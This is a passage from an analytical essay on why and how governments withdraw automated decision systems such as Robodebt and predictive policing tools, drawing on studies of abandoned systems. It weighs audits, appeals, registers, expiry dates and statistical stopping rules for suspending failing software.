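| Critical government review | 12 |

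Doubts about effectiveness were the most common factor, which is encouraging, but an agency may have started to doubt its system only after reading about it in a newspaper. Redden and colleagues do not say whether the doubts or the media coverage came first. Of the 31 systems that governments cancelled after putting them into use, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge. Nine of the 19 cases of legal action were city councils passing bans, so only about ten involved lawsuits or formal complaints.

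*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) traces the sequence of events in 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which led at least one organisation using the system to abandon it. Most of these organisations did so voluntarily. When courts or regulators ended a system under existing law, it took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care had been cut by an algorithm spent 2,000 hours on the case and over $40,000 on experts before winning a settlement. The study includes only campaigns with plenty of public documentation, so it misses systems that agencies quietly dropped after their own tests and probably overstates the role of the press and protest.

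For *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a public database of AI incidents and controversies and found 91 abandoned systems, 85% of which were already in use when they were dropped. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 cases. A survey of 28 people who worked on AI then produced 12 more cases, many of which had ended before launch. Eleven of these projects had run into development problems, such as missing data or poor performance, and only three had raised ethical concerns.

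Much of the difference probably comes from where the researchers looked, because a database of controversies will contain few projects that failed in private. The survey is also too small to show how common each reason is. But together the two sources suggest that outsiders mainly stop systems already in use, while developers stop many others earlier for practical reasons. Five people in the survey described projects that continued even though they thought the work should have stopped. One had warned about false output from a language model, but the client wanted to try AI first.

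Withdrawal doesn't always last. Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases from their study because the system later returned. Malta, for example, stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Withdrawing a system also doesn't undo its past decisions. Most of the organisations that Johnson and colleagues studied did not reconsider those decisions, so Robodebt's refunds were an exception.

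### Dropping a system after one failure

Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years piloting software that predicted child maltreatment when the Associated Press published a critical story. Within two weeks the department decided to stop using the software, according to Johnson and colleagues. A US senator had also asked the department about racial bias in the software.

The department may have been right, but neither a news story nor a senator's questions can show whether its staff make better or less biased decisions without the software. In Grimon and Mills's trial, a different algorithm for similar work reduced child injuries and the surveillance of Black children. After four years, Oregon should have been able to make its own comparison.

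People forgive machines less easily than they forgive one another, so a visible failure can get a system withdrawn even if it makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced. Suppose software makes an average of two serious mistakes per 1,000 cases and staff make five. The software has an 86% chance of making at least one serious mistake in its first 1,000 cases. If an agency then returns the work to staff, serious mistakes will rise by an average of three per 1,000 cases.

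One failure can still be reason enough to stop using a system if it reveals a fault that will recur. A single false Robodebt bill showed that everyone with similar earnings would get a similar bill. When software misses a tumour, the scan may be unusual, or the software may be unable to read images from one kind of scanner. The hospital can find out by checking other scans from the same machine, and can suspend the software for that machine while it checks.

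Studies of abandoned systems can't show how often agencies drop good ones, because they record why people stopped, not how well the alternative performed. Six of the 12 abandoned projects in Chappidi and Singh's survey were short of money, expertise or other resources, but that shortage doesn't show that they would have failed.

### Audits and appeals

There is some evidence that independent audits help get failing systems withdrawn, but it comes only from individual cases. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside reviewers to assess PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was trying out, and their review informed its decision not to adopt the system. Another audit, *Gender Shades*, measured how the accuracy of commercial facial recognition differed by race and gender. Johnson and colleagues report that many organisations cited it when they suspended the sale or use of such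 software.

The Ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt helped keep the scheme in place, because ministers used its conclusions to defend it. An auditor who relies on an agency's explanations can be misled by them. Someone who had checked 200 randomly chosen debts against payslips would have seen the problem.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a legal duty for public servants to help the Ombudsman, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that the government had carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on agencies' responses to the Ombudsman. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), published the same month, Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for a law on how the public service uses automated decisions.

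The tribunal that heard appeals against Robodebt debts had already identified the scheme's fault in 2017. The Federal Court, quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, said that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing against them. The Royal Commission recommended that the departments track important decisions and that the tribunal's successor publish them. This would make it harder for departments to correct individual cases while ignoring the fault they share.

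An agency that counts successful appeals also needs to check cases that nobody appealed. Suppose it issues 1,000 debts, 50 people appeal and 40 of them win. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 80% success rate can't be applied to all the debts. If the agency checks 100 of the other 950 at random and finds that ten are wrong, it can estimate that about 95 of the 950 are wrong. Adding the 40 successful appeals gives about 135 wrong debts, or 13.5% of the total.

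### Registers and incident reports

People can at least learn from a public register that a system exists. Pittsburgh had been trying out a predictive policing algorithm for more than a year before the public learned of it. But a register without results is weak evidence of whether a system should continue, and Canada's mainly describes what the systems do. Redden and colleagues note that advocates of registers want them to include audit results. Appeal outcomes and measured error rates would also help. There is no good evidence yet that registers lead agencies to withdraw bad systems.

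The evidence that incident reports lead to withdrawal is also weak. Fewer than 5% of the 2,109 entries in the database that Chappidi and Singh searched in October 2025 involved an abandoned system. Many of the other systems may have been worth keeping, and the database may not record every abandonment.

A count of incidents, such as wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition, can't show whether a system is worse than the alternative unless people know how often it is used. Researchers compare driverless taxis' crashes with the distance driven. An agency could similarly publish the number of decisions made with its software and the number of mistakes, along with the same figures for staff who work without it.

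### Expiry dates and stopping rules

If a system's approval has an expiry date, officials who want to keep the system have to make a fresh case for it, rather than someone having to make a case for stopping it. Expired approval is not among the factors that Redden and colleagues counted, perhaps because few approvals expire.

The closest recent test is the April 2026 US deadline for high-impact AI, when a few federal agencies retired systems but others reclassified theirs. Robodebt gives another reason to doubt that renewal decisions stop failing systems, because the government twice extended the scheme to cover more years, in the mid-year budget updates for 2015 and 2016–17. A renewal can repeat the original mistake if the approver hears only from the people who run the system. Renewals would be more useful if the approver had to see new results collected by someone else.

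A stopping rule sets out in advance which results will halt a system. For example, a benefits agency might decide it can tolerate errors in 5% of debts. Every month it would check 200 debts at random and pause the system if 20 or more were wrong. The chance of a pause in any month is about 0.3% if the true error rate is 5%, and a pause is almost certain if the rate is 20%. The rule would also protect a good system from an overreaction, because one case, however bad, would not trigger it.

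Over three years of monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm at a 5% error rate rises to about 9%, so the rule should lead to a pause and a larger check before anyone withdraws the system permanently. Agencies also need a separate rule for rare but terrible mistakes, which a sample of 200 would probably miss. None of the three studies of abandoned systems tests whether stopping rules work in practice. Officials could weaken a rule once the results look bad, so agencies should publish it before launch.

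Someone also needs the power to enforce the rule. *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, a FedScoop opinion piece by the lawyer Arthur Sidney, argues that before agencies deploy a system, they should decide who can suspend it. The Australian tribunal could set aside the debts in the cases before it, but Human Services kept using the same method for everyone else.

An agency can also keep the ability to work without the system, for example by having staff decide a random 5% of cases without seeing the software's output. With 20,000 cases a year, that would give it 1,000 human decisions to compare with the software's, and some caseworkers would still know how to do the job if the agency had to switch the software off.
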